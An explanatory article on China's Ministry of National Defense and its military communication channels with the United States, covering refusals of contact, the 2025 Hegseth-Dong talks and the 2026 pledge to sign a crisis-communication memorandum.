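# China's Ministry of National Defense and military ties with the United States since January 2025

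## The ministry and the military channels it had with Washington by January 2025

China's Ministry of National Defense is the government body that handles the armed forces' dealings with foreign militaries and speaks for them in public. The armed forces, known as the People's Liberation Army (PLA), take their orders from the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, not from the ministry. The ministry is still nominally the Pentagon's counterpart, and its minister is the official a US defence secretary calls. US and Chinese ships and aircraft operate close to one another in the South China Sea and around Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, and the two governments have built several channels to keep an accident there from escalating. Those channels have repeatedly broken down and reopened. The latest reopening, in Donald Trump's second term, led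 the two militaries to agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, but they had not signed it by December 2026.

### What the ministry does, and who commands

According to Shanshan Mei, a political scientist at RAND, and Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, the ministry deals with foreign militaries and the press abroad. At home, it deals with other ministries, and with local governments over conscription and recruiting (Defense One, *Did China just demote its defense ministry?*, 2024). The minister is also responsible for defence mobilisation and national defence education, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why the role of Chinese defence minister isn't exactly what it sounds*. The ministry speaks to the public through regular press conferences. At the one on 29 October 2026 (Ministry of National Defense, 2026), the spokesman opened with a fairly typical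 item of routine business, an exchange programme for junior and mid-level officers from Southeast Asia.

Even the ministry's foreign contacts belong to it less than its name suggests. *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy* (Sbragia and Allen, 2022) traces the history of the office that arranges them. The Commission created a foreign liaison division in 1951, three years before the ministry existed, and for decades afterwards the ministry's foreign affairs bureau was the general staff's bureau under a second name. Since reforms in 2016, the work has belonged to an Office for International Military Cooperation, which again appears to be one organisation with separate names for the Commission and the ministry. The Chinese general who attends policy talks at the Pentagon uses the Commission's title.

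China's defence minister is an imperfect counterpart to the US defence secretary. Orders to US forces pass from the president through the secretary to commanders in the field. The minister is outside China's chain of command, so his assurances about how Chinese pilots will behave depend on whether the Central Military Commission is willing to order that behaviour.

Earlier ministers made up for this with a seat on the Commission, which gave them direct access to Xi, and with the rank of State Councilor, which gave them access to the premier. Dong Jun, an admiral and former commander of the navy, became minister in December 2023 and has had neither. A Party plenum in July 2024 passed him over for both. Dang wrote in *What will 2025 bring for China's Defence Minister Dong Jun* that previous ministers sat on the podium and received salutes at ceremonies to promote generals, while Dong watched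 from the front row among dozens of other officers. Dang judged him arguably the least powerful defence minister since 1949. He holds the same grade as the heads of the PLA's theatre commands and services.

Xi's reason for keeping Dong off the Commission is uncertain. Dong's two predecessors, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, both fell in corruption cases, and in late 2024 Western media reported that Dong was under investigation too. Chinese officials denied it, and he resumed his duties. Xi may have distrusted him, or may have decided to reduce the minister's role, perhaps as a sign that military diplomacy with the United States was a low priority. Mei and Blasko leaned towards the second explanation in Defense One. Tran and Zhang also thought that his exclusion need not mean distrust, and in February 2026 they rated him the officer most likely to join (*Defense Minister Dong Jun Leading Contender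 for CMC Seat*, 2026). He had not joined by 29 October 2026, when ABC News listed the Commission's members as Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin (*China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026). Dong was still minister three weeks later, when he met his British counterpart (China Military Online, *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart*, 2026).

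Mei and Blasko suggested that a US secretary who wants to reach someone with real authority over the PLA could ask for a vice chairman of the Commission instead. But Xi has since purged both men who were vice chairmen when Mei and Blasko wrote.

### The standing channels

The oldest channel still in use is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which naval and air officers use to review safety at sea and in the air. Working groups from the PLA and US Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for US forces in the region, prepare a plenary led by two-star officers. IDSA's *China Military Digest November 2024* (2024), a bulletin from an Indian research institute, reports that the delegations at the November 2024 plenary reviewed the year's compliance with a code of conduct for encounters between ships and aircraft.

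Senior calls go over the defence telephone link. On 29 February 2008, the United States announced a formal agreement to set up the link, after years of talks and a direct appeal from George W. Bush to Hu Jintao, then China's president (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, first used it that April for a short conversation with his counterpart Liang Guanglie (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*). The link now carries video, but neither side is obliged to answer a call.

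The highest-level calls on the link are between the two ministers, and they began with that first conversation in 2008. One side asks for a call and the other accepts or declines. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024), the Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, describes the purpose as exchanging "authoritative official views" on the defence relationship and on international security.

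A level below, the head of Indo-Pacific Command can speak with the commander of a PLA theatre, one of the five regional commands that control China's conventional forces. The Eastern Theater Command faces Taiwan and the Southern faces the South China Sea, so these calls involve the commanders closest to the ships and aircraft that might collide. Joe Biden and Xi agreed to the calls in November 2023. According to the American account, the two leaders were resuming such calls, while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, used "resume" for the other channels and "conduct" for this one.

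The Defense Policy Coordination Talks bring together a US deputy assistant secretary of defence and a deputy director of the Commission's cooperation office. They cover the whole relationship, including which of the year's planned contacts have yet to take place. The two sides held the sixteenth round by video in September 2021.

The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, a much newer channel, first met on 28 and 29 October 2020, also by video. Sbragia and Allen listed its subjects as the concepts of crisis communication, prevention and management. Working-level officials use it to discuss how the two sides should communicate when tension is high, but the group does not handle crises. It did not meet again until October 2024, and its fourth session took place in November 2026.

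These channels did not cover some major subjects. In December 2024 Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the region, described an "explicit refusal" by Beijing to discuss its military modernisation. He also said the two sides were not having the strategic conversations he thought necessary about risk in space and cyber operations (Defense One, 2024).

### From the break of August 2022 to the refusal of November 2024

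Both governments have suspended these contacts in the past. Washington did so in 1989 over the Tiananmen crackdown and re-engaged in 1993 (Kan, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, 2013). The PLA suspended military dialogue in October 2008 over US arms sales to Taiwan, six months after Gates's first call on the new link (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, 2009).

China ended most military talks with the United States in August 2022 in response to a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Chinese forces also grew more aggressive in the Taiwan Strait, according to Robertson (2024), *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*. Lloyd Austin, Biden's defence secretary, spoke with his Chinese counterpart once more in late 2022 and then not again for well over a year.

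According to the Pentagon, the Chinese side declined two requests in the first half of 2023 for a call between Austin and Wei Fenghe. It also ignored requests from the head of Indo-Pacific Command to speak with three theatre commanders, and declined to hold the policy talks or the maritime meetings. The Department of Defense still briefed Chinese officers on its cyber strategy in August and on its annual China report in October, under a 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities.

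The most public refusal came in June 2023, when Austin and Li Shangfu, by then the minister, both attended the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore. Washington had imposed sanctions on Li over his earlier role in buying weapons for the PLA, and Beijing said he would not talk with Austin while they remained in place. The two men shook hands but held no talks. Yamaguchi (2023), in *US defense secretary calls China's refusal to meet unfortunate*, reported that Austin had called the refusal unfortunate on his way to Singapore, two days after the US military accused a Chinese fighter of flying dangerously close to one of its reconnaissance aircraft.

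Beijing removed Li in October 2023. On 15 November Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to restore high-level communication, the policy talks and the maritime meetings, and to have theatre commanders speak by telephone. The Global Times reported that they did so "on the basis of equality and respect". The agreement did not include the crisis working group, which also resumed within a year.

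The countries' top uniformed officers spoke first, on 21 December 2023. The seventeenth round of policy talks followed at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024, which *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024) described as the first formal in-person meeting since communications resumed. Maritime working groups met in early April, and on 16 April Austin held his first video call with Dong. According to the Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024), Austin raised Ukraine, North Korea, the South China Sea and Taiwan. A senior US official told reporters that Beijing had asked for nothing in exchange for the talks and Washington had offered nothing.

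Austin and Dong met in person in Singapore on 31 May. Admiral Samuel Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command spoke with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command on 9 September, and the eighteenth policy talks took place in Beijing on 14 and 15 September. According to the Department of Defense's *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024), the US delegation objected to Chinese conduct towards Philippine vessels and to Chinese support for Russia's arms industry. It also pressed for the remaining contacts to take place before the end of the year. Wu Qian, a ministry spokesman, later said in remarks carried by Sina that the PLA had "progressively restored" its strategic communication and regular dialogues with the United States in 2024.

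The effect of the talks themselves is open to doubt. US officials credited China with halting its unsafe intercepts of US forces from November 2023, around the time of the summit and before most of the channels had reopened. The halt therefore looks more like a political decision by Xi than a result of talks between officers. Chinese harassment of Philippine ships continued.

In November 2024, Dong refused the Pentagon's offer of a meeting with Austin when both were due at a gathering of Asian defence ministers in Vientiane, Laos. Biden and Xi had met in Peru only days earlier. A senior US defence official told reporters that China declined because of US arms sales to Taiwan (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). In late October, Washington had announced two packages, one of radars worth up to $828 million and one of air defence systems worth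 up to $1.16 billion. The official doubted that the reason was sincere and pointed to earlier ones: the sanctions on Li, the Chinese spy balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, and Pelosi's visit. Around the time of Dong's refusal, the PLA also ignored a request for a call from the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Washington complains that Beijing treats military contact as "a tool to punish or reward the United States" when it should value the contact for its own sake. The Pentagon made this complaint to Congress in 2024, under Biden. Under Trump, the renamed Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) repeated it almost word for word. Beijing replies that Washington creates the conditions that disrupt contact, and that it cannot sanction a minister and expect to meet him, or sell weapons to Taiwan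 and expect talks to continue as before.

Each refusal followed a US action or, in the case of the balloon, a dispute between the two countries. But the sanctions explain less than Beijing claimed, because they concerned Li, and in the same year the PLA also turned down calls to his predecessor, Wei, and left requests to its theatre commanders unanswered. Arms sales are a more believable reason, since the PLA had also broken off dialogue over them in 2008. Even so, the November refusal was selective. Beijing withheld the meeting between ministers, but maritime officers held both a working group and their plenary that month, and the Department of War judged that Beijing found working-level contact useful for reading US intentions. Refusing a ministers' meeting does Beijing little practical harm and attracts wide attention.

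When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the two defence ministers had not spoken since their talks in Singapore almost eight months before. The maritime officers had already discussed topics for their 2025 working groups.

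## The defence ministers' contacts in 2025: the September call and the Kuala Lumpur meeting

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, first spoke with Dong Jun on 9 September 2025, more than seven months into the new administration. Before then, the two sides mostly commented on each other in public. In May Hegseth urged Asian allies to spend more on defence, citing a "real and potentially imminent" threat from China, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. He also said China was "credibly preparing" to use force to upend the balance of power in Asia, and AFP's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump-Xi meet* (2025) records a sharp rebuke from Beijing.

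A month earlier, on 24 April, the Ministry of National Defense had responded to other remarks by Hegseth. Its spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, blamed the obstacles to military exchanges on biased perceptions in Washington and said US officials were exaggerating a "China military threat", according to *China blames 'US perceptions' for stalled military exchanges* (Jiang, 2025). Zhang had taken a similar position in December 2024, while Biden was still in office, when he said the United States alone was responsible for the difficulties. He added then that the two militaries still had "effective communication through military diplomatic channels" (China Daily, 2024).

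Dong met other countries' ministers during these months. In May he spoke at a United Nations peacekeeping conference in Berlin and met his French, German, Italian and Nepalese counterparts there. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026), a review from the US Marine Corps University, credits him with 80 percent of the PLA's senior meetings in 2025.

Working-level contact with the United States was infrequent but did not stop. Maritime officers held two working groups in 2025, one before the ministers met and one after, in November. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged in May that military communication had been "limited" since Trump's return, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels, Hegseth says* (2025).

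### The video call of 9 September

Both governments published their accounts of the call on 10 September. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's Call* (2025) has only five sentences. The Chinese ministry's release is longer, and the state newspaper China Daily reported its contents in English that evening in *China's defense minister says containment efforts 'unworkable'* (Jiang, 2025). The table compares the two accounts.

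| Subject | The Pentagon's account | The ministry's account, as given by Jiang |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the call | No mention | Hegseth |
| Conflict | The United States does not seek it | "No conflict and no confrontation" is a shared consensus and a "bottom line" |
| US aims towards China | No pursuit of "regime change or strangulation" | Efforts to contain, deter or interfere with China are "absolutely unworkable" |
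| Taiwan | No mention | Attempts to back independence by force, or to use Taiwan to contain China, "will be thwarted" |
| South China Sea | No mention, though the United States will protect "vital interests" in the Asia-Pacific | China works with the region for stability, and opposes provocations by "certain countries" and disruption by "external powers" |
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid, pragmatic and constructive" |
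| What comes next | The two men agreed to further discussions | Both sides should add "substantive content" to the relationship |

The two accounts agree on little beyond the tone and the wish to avoid conflict. The Pentagon's readout of Austin's first call with Dong had listed several disputes, including Taiwan and the South China Sea. Its readout of Hegseth's call named none and used the general phrase about vital interests instead. It also called the region the "Asia-Pacific", the name Beijing prefers, rather than Washington's usual "Indo-Pacific". Hegseth may still have raised Taiwan on the call, but the Pentagon chose not to publicize the subject.

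Only the Pentagon's text includes an assurance that the United States is not seeking regime change in China. It is unusual for a defence secretary to put this in writing, since it responds to a suspicion that the United States wants to bring down Communist Party rule. The Chinese ministry may have left it out because repeating it would concede that foreigners could properly comment on the Party's rule. In the ministry's version, Dong spoke instead about containment, a broader complaint that covers US alliances and arms sales as well as any plan to bring down the government in Beijing. The Pentagon's text contains no promise about containment.

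The ministry emphasized that the United States had requested the conversation, as did *China urges U.S. to respect core interests* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. After Beijing's refusals in earlier years, this detail presented China as the party granting the conversation.

### The meeting in Kuala Lumpur

The Pentagon also asked for a meeting in person at the annual gathering of Southeast Asian defence ministers and their partners. Dong had refused to see Austin at the same event in Vientiane in 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 29 October that, according to a senior US defence official travelling with Hegseth, the Pentagon had sent the request several weeks before and "we're still waiting to hear back from the PLA". When a reporter in Beijing asked Zhang Xiaogang the next day whether the meeting would take place, he replied that China was open to developing military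 ties and hoped that the United States would meet it halfway (Jiang, 2025, *China open to developing military ties with US*). Beijing left the question open, at least publicly, until the day Trump and Xi met.

Biden and Xi had met just days before Dong refused to meet Austin in Vientiane in 2024, so the presidents' summit in 2025 does not by itself explain why Dong agreed to a meeting that year. Arms sales to Taiwan, Beijing's stated reason for the 2024 refusal, are a clearer difference between the two years. In 2025 the Trump administration had reportedly halted a $400 million package, according to The Washington Times' report on the meeting (2025). Dong was also dealing with a new administration in 2025, whereas Austin had been about to leave office. Either difference could explain why Dong accepted, but the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

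Hegseth and Dong met in Kuala Lumpur on the morning of Friday 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. Press reports give conflicting dates for these meetings, partly because Kuala Lumpur was twelve hours ahead of Washington, where it was still Thursday evening when Hegseth and Dong met. They talked for about 75 minutes, according to the pool report cited in Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China's Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). It was the first in-person meeting between the two countries' defence chiefs since Austin and Dong met in Singapore in May 2024.

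This time the Pentagon named the disputes in its statement, which The Washington Times quoted. It said Hegseth raised "serious U.S. concerns" about Chinese activity in the South China Sea, around Taiwan and towards US allies. He also spoke of keeping a balance of power in the "Indo-Pacific", returning to the usual name for the region. He repeated that the United States did not seek conflict, and said it would "stoutly defend its interests".

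Most of the material on disputes in the ministry's release concerned Taiwan. *Chinese, US defense chiefs hold talks in Malaysia* (Jiang, 2025) gives the fullest report of the release. Dong called reunification an "unstoppable trend of history", asked Washington to speak and act prudently, and urged it to oppose Taiwanese independence unequivocally, which goes beyond asking it not to support independence. Hegseth told reporters he had informed Dong that the US position on Taiwan "remains unchanged". A source close to the meeting told The Washington Times that Dong's explanation of the Taiwan question had been unusually detailed. Trump, by contrast, said that he and Xi had not discussed Taiwan the day before, according to AFP's *Chinese defence minister seeks 'trust' with US but cautions over Taiwan* (2025).

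The ministry mentioned the South China Sea in its account of the September call, but the Pentagon did not. After the October meeting, the Pentagon mentioned it, while the ministry's release, in Jiang's account, referred only to "other issues". Neither side's published account of either contact mentions artificial intelligence or nuclear weapons.

Dong also tried to hold Hegseth to his earlier disclaimer. Jiang said Dong hoped Washington would match its words with actions by neither containing China nor seeking conflict. *Chinese defense minister meets US counterpart in Malaysia* (2025), a shorter English report from the state news agency Xinhua, called this a "commitment" for the United States to honour. According to the September readout, however, Hegseth had ruled out strangling China, but not containing it. He may have said more in private than the Pentagon published, but on the published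 record the ministry credited him with a broader promise than he had made.

The two accounts also differ on what the militaries should do next. The Pentagon said it would continue discussions with the PLA "on matters of mutual importance". In the ministry's account, Dong called for high-level strategic communication, more policy-level communication to "enhance trust and dispel misgivings", better interaction among front-line personnel, and exchanges between military academies and scholars. Most of this meant making more use of channels the two militaries already had: calls and meetings between ministers, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and the maritime consultations.

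### Hegseth's announcement of military channels

On Saturday 1 November Hegseth told Southeast Asian defence ministers that China's actions in the South China Sea were increasingly destabilising, and urged them to strengthen their maritime forces. He described China's declaration of a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, which China seized from the Philippines in 2012, as an attempt to coerce new territorial claims. Within hours he wrote on X that relations between the United States and China had "never been better".

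In the same post, Hegseth wrote that he and Dong had agreed that the two countries should "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and deescalate" when problems arose, with "more meetings on that coming soon" (Pritchett, 2025, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*). According to TRT World, he also used Trump's term for the summit with Xi, "G2 meeting", and promised that his department would follow the president's example with "peace through strength, mutual respect, and positive relations".

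He also said that he had spoken with Dong again since their meeting. AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels* places this second exchange late on Saturday. The post went up early on Sunday in Malaysia, according to Manila Bulletin's *US urges ASEAN to be firm in countering China* (2025). It was still Saturday in Washington, so the copy embedded in Mothership's *US, China to set up direct military communication* (2025) is dated 1 November. Al Jazeera reported a telephone call on the night before a Saturday post, which would move the exchange to Friday, but it probably mixed the two time zones. AP reported that the two men spoke on the sidelines of the conference, so it is also unclear whether they spoke by telephone or in person.

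"Set up" was an odd phrase to use, because the two countries had had a defence telephone link since 2008 and maritime consultations since 1998. They were also about to hold their nineteenth round of policy talks, which took place that December, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. Hegseth had spoken to Dong by video less than two months before. AFP's report used the word "reboot" and added that such channels had existed for years but had at times fallen out of use. Other outlets made the announcement sound newer than it was. Pritchett's headline for Fox News referred to a "direct military hotline", though Hegseth's post does not mention a hotline. On 25 November the Indo-Pacific Defense Forum's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025) was still describing an "initiative"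 that Hegseth had announced.

### What the ministry confirmed

Beijing did not immediately comment on the post. The ministry's release on the Kuala Lumpur meeting mentioned no new channels, but it was issued on 31 October, before Hegseth's post, so the omission is not a denial of his claim. The Pentagon's statement on the meeting, as quoted by The Washington Times, did not announce any either. Both omissions would make sense if Hegseth and Dong agreed on the channels only in their second exchange.

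The foreign ministry could have responded at its regular briefing on Monday 3 November, but nobody asked about military channels and the spokeswoman did not bring them up, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 3, 2025* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Reporters did ask about Trump's claim that China was secretly testing nuclear weapons and about a US threat to raise tariffs.

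At the defence ministry's monthly press conference on 27 November, spokesman Jiang Bin discussed the maritime consultations that the two militaries had held in Hawaii from 18 to 20 November. He said their purpose was to implement the "consensus between the two countries' defense ministers" on strengthening communication between troops on the ground, to avoid misunderstanding and manage crises. CCTV+'s *China-USA/Military Meetings* (2025) has the full statement. Asked about further exchanges, Jiang said that the two sides were in contact at the working level and would release information in due course.

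He thus confirmed that the ministers had agreed on something concerning the risk of accidents, but he softened Hegseth's claim considerably. By his account, they had agreed to *strengthen* communication, and the first result was a meeting under a 1998 agreement. He did not date the consensus or mention Hegseth's post. His wording is close to Dong's request on 31 October for more positive interaction among front-line personnel, so he may have been referring to that day's meeting rather than the exchange the day after.

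### A new opening or old arrangements restated

It is reasonable to argue that a channel between the ministers had opened. In under eight weeks, they went from no contact to a call, a meeting and, by Hegseth's account, another conversation. Reuters' *US will 'stoutly defend' its interests, defence secretary tells China* (2025) described the meeting as the latest sign of "gradually improving" defence communication. Hegseth brought Admiral Paparo of Indo-Pacific Command, who appears beside him in a photograph of the talks. Interviewed for the Global Times article *Defense minister Dong Jun meets Hegseth in Malaysia* (Chen and Guo, 2025), Zhuo Hua, an international affairs expert at Beijing Foreign Studies University, took the presence of front-line commanders as a sign that both sides cared about managing risk. An unnamed Chinese military expert told the newspaper that the meeting helped to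 restore strategic communication.

Hegseth may also have meant that the two countries still had to set up a channel that officers could rely on during an incident. According to Al Jazeera, CSIS had noted in May that they had no channels for crisis management. The two militaries do have standing arrangements, but most of these are scheduled meetings, and the telephone link works only if the other side picks up.

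The circumstances of the post are the main reason to doubt that it announced anything new. Trump telephoned Hegseth on the day of the speech to the Southeast Asian ministers, and Hegseth then toned down his criticism, "apparently at the president's urging", according to The Washington Times of 6 November 2025. Bridget Welsh, an analyst of Southeast Asian politics, told AP that the post was "damage control". She also thought it reflected two currents in US policy, one that treats China as a threat and one that treats it as a possible partner. If Hegseth needed something friendly to say about China that evening, he could have described an agreement to keep talking as an agreement to set up something new.

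The Hawaii meeting does not show whether the ministers' contacts made a difference, although Jiang Bin presented it as their work. It was an annual session, and the maritime officers had begun discussing topics for their 2025 working groups before Trump took office, so they would probably have met in November anyway. Still, Beijing has cancelled these sessions when relations were poor, and a minister's approval makes it easier for officers to hold them and have useful discussions.

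Based on the evidence available in November 2025, the ministers had probably agreed to use existing channels more, and Hegseth described this as creating them. A new arrangement would have had a name, a set of participants or a rule about answering calls, and neither government announced any of these that month. Damage control explains the timing and enthusiasm of Hegseth's post but not all of its content, since the ministry's spokesman later confirmed, in reply to a press question, that the ministers had reached a consensus.

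## Crisis communication: from the promise of channels to an unsigned memorandum

Hegseth promised channels for use when something goes wrong. An officer dealing with an accident cannot wait for the next annual meeting, so he depends on the defence telephone link and on someone in Beijing having permission to answer it.

### How a message would pass

If a Chinese fighter and a US reconnaissance aircraft collided over the South China Sea, nearby ships and aircraft could speak by radio at once, without approval from either capital. The rules of behaviour that the two militaries agreed in 2014 encourage such contact. It would help crews keep clear of one another, but it would not settle who recovers the wreckage or whether either side sends more forces.

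In a crisis, the US commander reports to the Pentagon, and the defence secretary asks for a call. The request goes to the Office for International Military Cooperation, which arranges the PLA's foreign contacts.

That office probably cannot grant the request by itself. Permission presumably has to come from the Central Military Commission and, in a serious incident, from Xi. Beijing does not explain how it makes such decisions, but its command structure leaves few other possibilities. If permission comes, the two staffs set a time and the minister takes the call with a position others have approved. He can listen, object and promise to report. The US message must then go up to the Commission and down to the theatre commander before anything changes at the scene.

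A call from Admiral Paparo to a theatre commander would bypass part of this route, because the theatre commander controls the forces involved. But he probably also needs Beijing's permission to answer, and in 2023 three theatre commanders did not respond to requests for similar calls.

Crisis messages usually go unanswered because officers lack permission to respond. In 2015 the two militaries completed an annex on using the telephone link in a crisis, yet the Chinese side still turned down calls in 2023. A refusal need not mean that Beijing wants an incident to escalate. An officer who talks before the leadership has settled its version of events risks contradicting it, and because so few people can approve that version, the response will be slow in the first hours. Beijing may also refuse to talk to show anger, and US officials waiting for an answer cannot easily tell which reason applies.

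### The balloon of February 2023

The best-documented failure of crisis communication began at the start of February 2023, when a large Chinese balloon drifted across Montana. The Pentagon disclosed it on 2 February. The next day, China's foreign ministry expressed regret and described it as a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The US government called it a surveillance balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. A US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

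Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, but Beijing declined. The Pentagon's spokesman, Brigadier General Patrick Ryder, made the refusal public on 7 February and said that lines of communication mattered most at moments like this. Two days later Tan Kefei, a spokesman for the Chinese ministry, said that China had declined because the United States had used force against a civilian airship, which had not created a "proper atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk.

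The refusal probably did little practical harm. The balloon was already in the sea when the Pentagon asked for the call, and no Chinese forces were nearby. Diplomats also kept talking. The foreign ministry protested to the US embassy, and Blinken met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Munich two weeks later. But although the technology worked and the Pentagon had asked for the right person, Beijing refused because of the incident the call was meant to discuss. If a call requires a good atmosphere, the link will be least available just after ships or aircraft collide.

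### What each side wants from a channel

The United States holds that the two militaries should be able to talk whatever the state of relations. At the Shangri-La Dialogue in June 2023, when Li Shangfu would not meet him, Austin said, "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity." The United States expects its forces to keep operating in international waters and airspace near China, and Chinese forces to keep shadowing them. It reasons that accidents will sometimes follow, so the two sides need a quick way to explain what happened.

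Li answered from the same stage a day later. Asked about recent near misses, he said they had all happened near China, not near other countries. He argued that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and military aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. Chinese officials and scholars have added that a dependable hotline could make US commanders bolder, since they would expect to resolve any incident by talking.

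Li's argument has some force, because fewer close encounters would mean fewer collisions, and a telephone call comes only after the damage is done. But the remedy would require Washington to give up operations that it regards as lawful and that its allies rely on, and it would not reduce the risk from Chinese ships and aircraft operating around Taiwan or the Philippines. It also would not have helped in the balloon incident, which took place over Montana. The US position has a weakness too, because Washington treats the channel as a neutral safety device, while Beijing sees agreeing to discuss the safety of US patrols as a step towards accepting them.

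This disagreement affects what the working-level meetings can achieve. US officials want procedures from them, while Chinese statements about the meetings mostly concern the political relationship.

### From Hawaii to Victoria

Officials held maritime consultations in Hawaii in November 2025 and the nineteenth round of policy talks in December. Also in December, the Trump administration announced arms sales to Taiwan worth more than $10 billion, far larger than the two packages Beijing had cited when Dong refused to meet Austin in 2024. China sanctioned US arms companies and held large exercises around the island at the end of the month.

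Even so, maritime officers from both sides met in Hawaii again on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They reviewed how crews had followed the rules for encounters since the 2025 meeting. Either side may have quietly postponed other contacts during the winter, but the ministry's statements from later in 2026 mention no suspension. This time, Beijing seems to have punished the companies without suspending the talks.

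It is still unclear whether the channels can withstand arms sales. Chen (2026) reported in *And Apec makes 4?* that, by June, new sales to Taiwan were likely to stay on hold while Trump planned another trip to China. With sales on hold, Beijing had less reason to break off contact in the second half of the year.

The meetings also continued through Xi's purges, although the purges changed who attended. The Party expelled Lin Xiangyang, head of the Eastern Theater Command, in October 2025, and General Yang Zhibin had replaced him by the end of the year. A US commander who had built a working relationship with Lin would have had to start again with Yang.

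Paparo first met Yang at a conference of Asia-Pacific defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, held from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Yang, whose forces face Taiwan, is arguably the most useful Chinese officer for Paparo to know. The two agreed that open high-level channels reduce the risk of miscalculation and help their forces deal with each other safely and professionally, according to Sputnik's *中美两大战区司令首度会晤，聚焦降低军事误判风险* (2026).

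The ministry gave the meeting much less prominence. On 4 September its spokesman, Jiang Bin, talked about Yang's delegation, its keynote speech and China's contribution to regional peace. In the Global Times' account of his remarks, the meeting with the Americans appears only as one of several that the delegation held.

### The promise to sign

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported that the two sides had been discussing better communication channels. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), quoting a release published after Xi finished his trip on 25 September, reported that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". They also agreed to keep cooperating on the search for the remains of US soldiers in China, a long-standing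 humanitarian project.

This was more definite than anything Hegseth and Dong had announced in 2025, because it named a document and a subject. It gave no date or terms, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". According to the report, China's foreign ministry said the two countries had agreed to sign the document, while both governments together stated a looser aim of accelerating work on military crisis communications. The leaders agreed at the same summit to set up a separate channel for incidents involving AI.

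Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That is a fair reading of the intention, but whether the memorandum would achieve it depends on its terms. Repeating the value of communication would add little to the 2015 annex. Setting a deadline for answering, or letting a duty officer in Beijing take a first call without waiting for the Commission, would address the point where messages have stopped.

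The ministers had an opportunity to take this further in late October, when the Philippines hosted the annual defence ministers' gathering at which they had met the year before. Hegseth attended and proposed a new framework for defence cooperation with Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026). China sent only the defence attaché from its embassy in Manila.

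The cause this time was a quarrel with the hosts. Gilberto Teodoro, the Philippine defence secretary, had considered it difficult to invite China at all, and he said Manila sent notice only seven days before the ministers met. China Daily's *A late invitation, a regional cost* (2026) called the timing highly unusual and the form discourteous. Because the US and Chinese ministers so often depend on conferences hosted by others, a third country's dispute with Beijing can easily prevent them from meeting.

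### The working group in Washington

The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the US delegation. Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the Commission's cooperation office, led the Chinese delegation. Both rank below the officials who lead the policy talks.

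According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which summarises the Department of War's statement, the two countries agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" to reduce risk. They also discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly. The Department expected to continue discussions with the PLA in the coming months.

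Calling the group's meetings "annual" overstates how regularly it has met. Its first two sessions were four years apart, and it must have held its third between October 2024 and November 2026. Its meetings have been close to yearly only recently, with three sessions in about two years.

On 13 November, the Chinese ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, discussed the session after a reporter cited the US statement and asked about relations between the two militaries. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English in *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026). Chen said the two sides had an "in-depth exchange of views" on carrying out the presidents' consensus, strengthening communication and avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. He added that China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military" and that the two defence establishments had "maintained coordination on dialogues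 at different levels". He said he hoped Washington would help manage differences properly.

Chen did not mention additional channels or faster ways of communicating, the two most practical subjects in the American account. Neither he nor Newsroom America's summary mentioned the memorandum, although the group exists to discuss the subjects the memorandum is supposed to cover.

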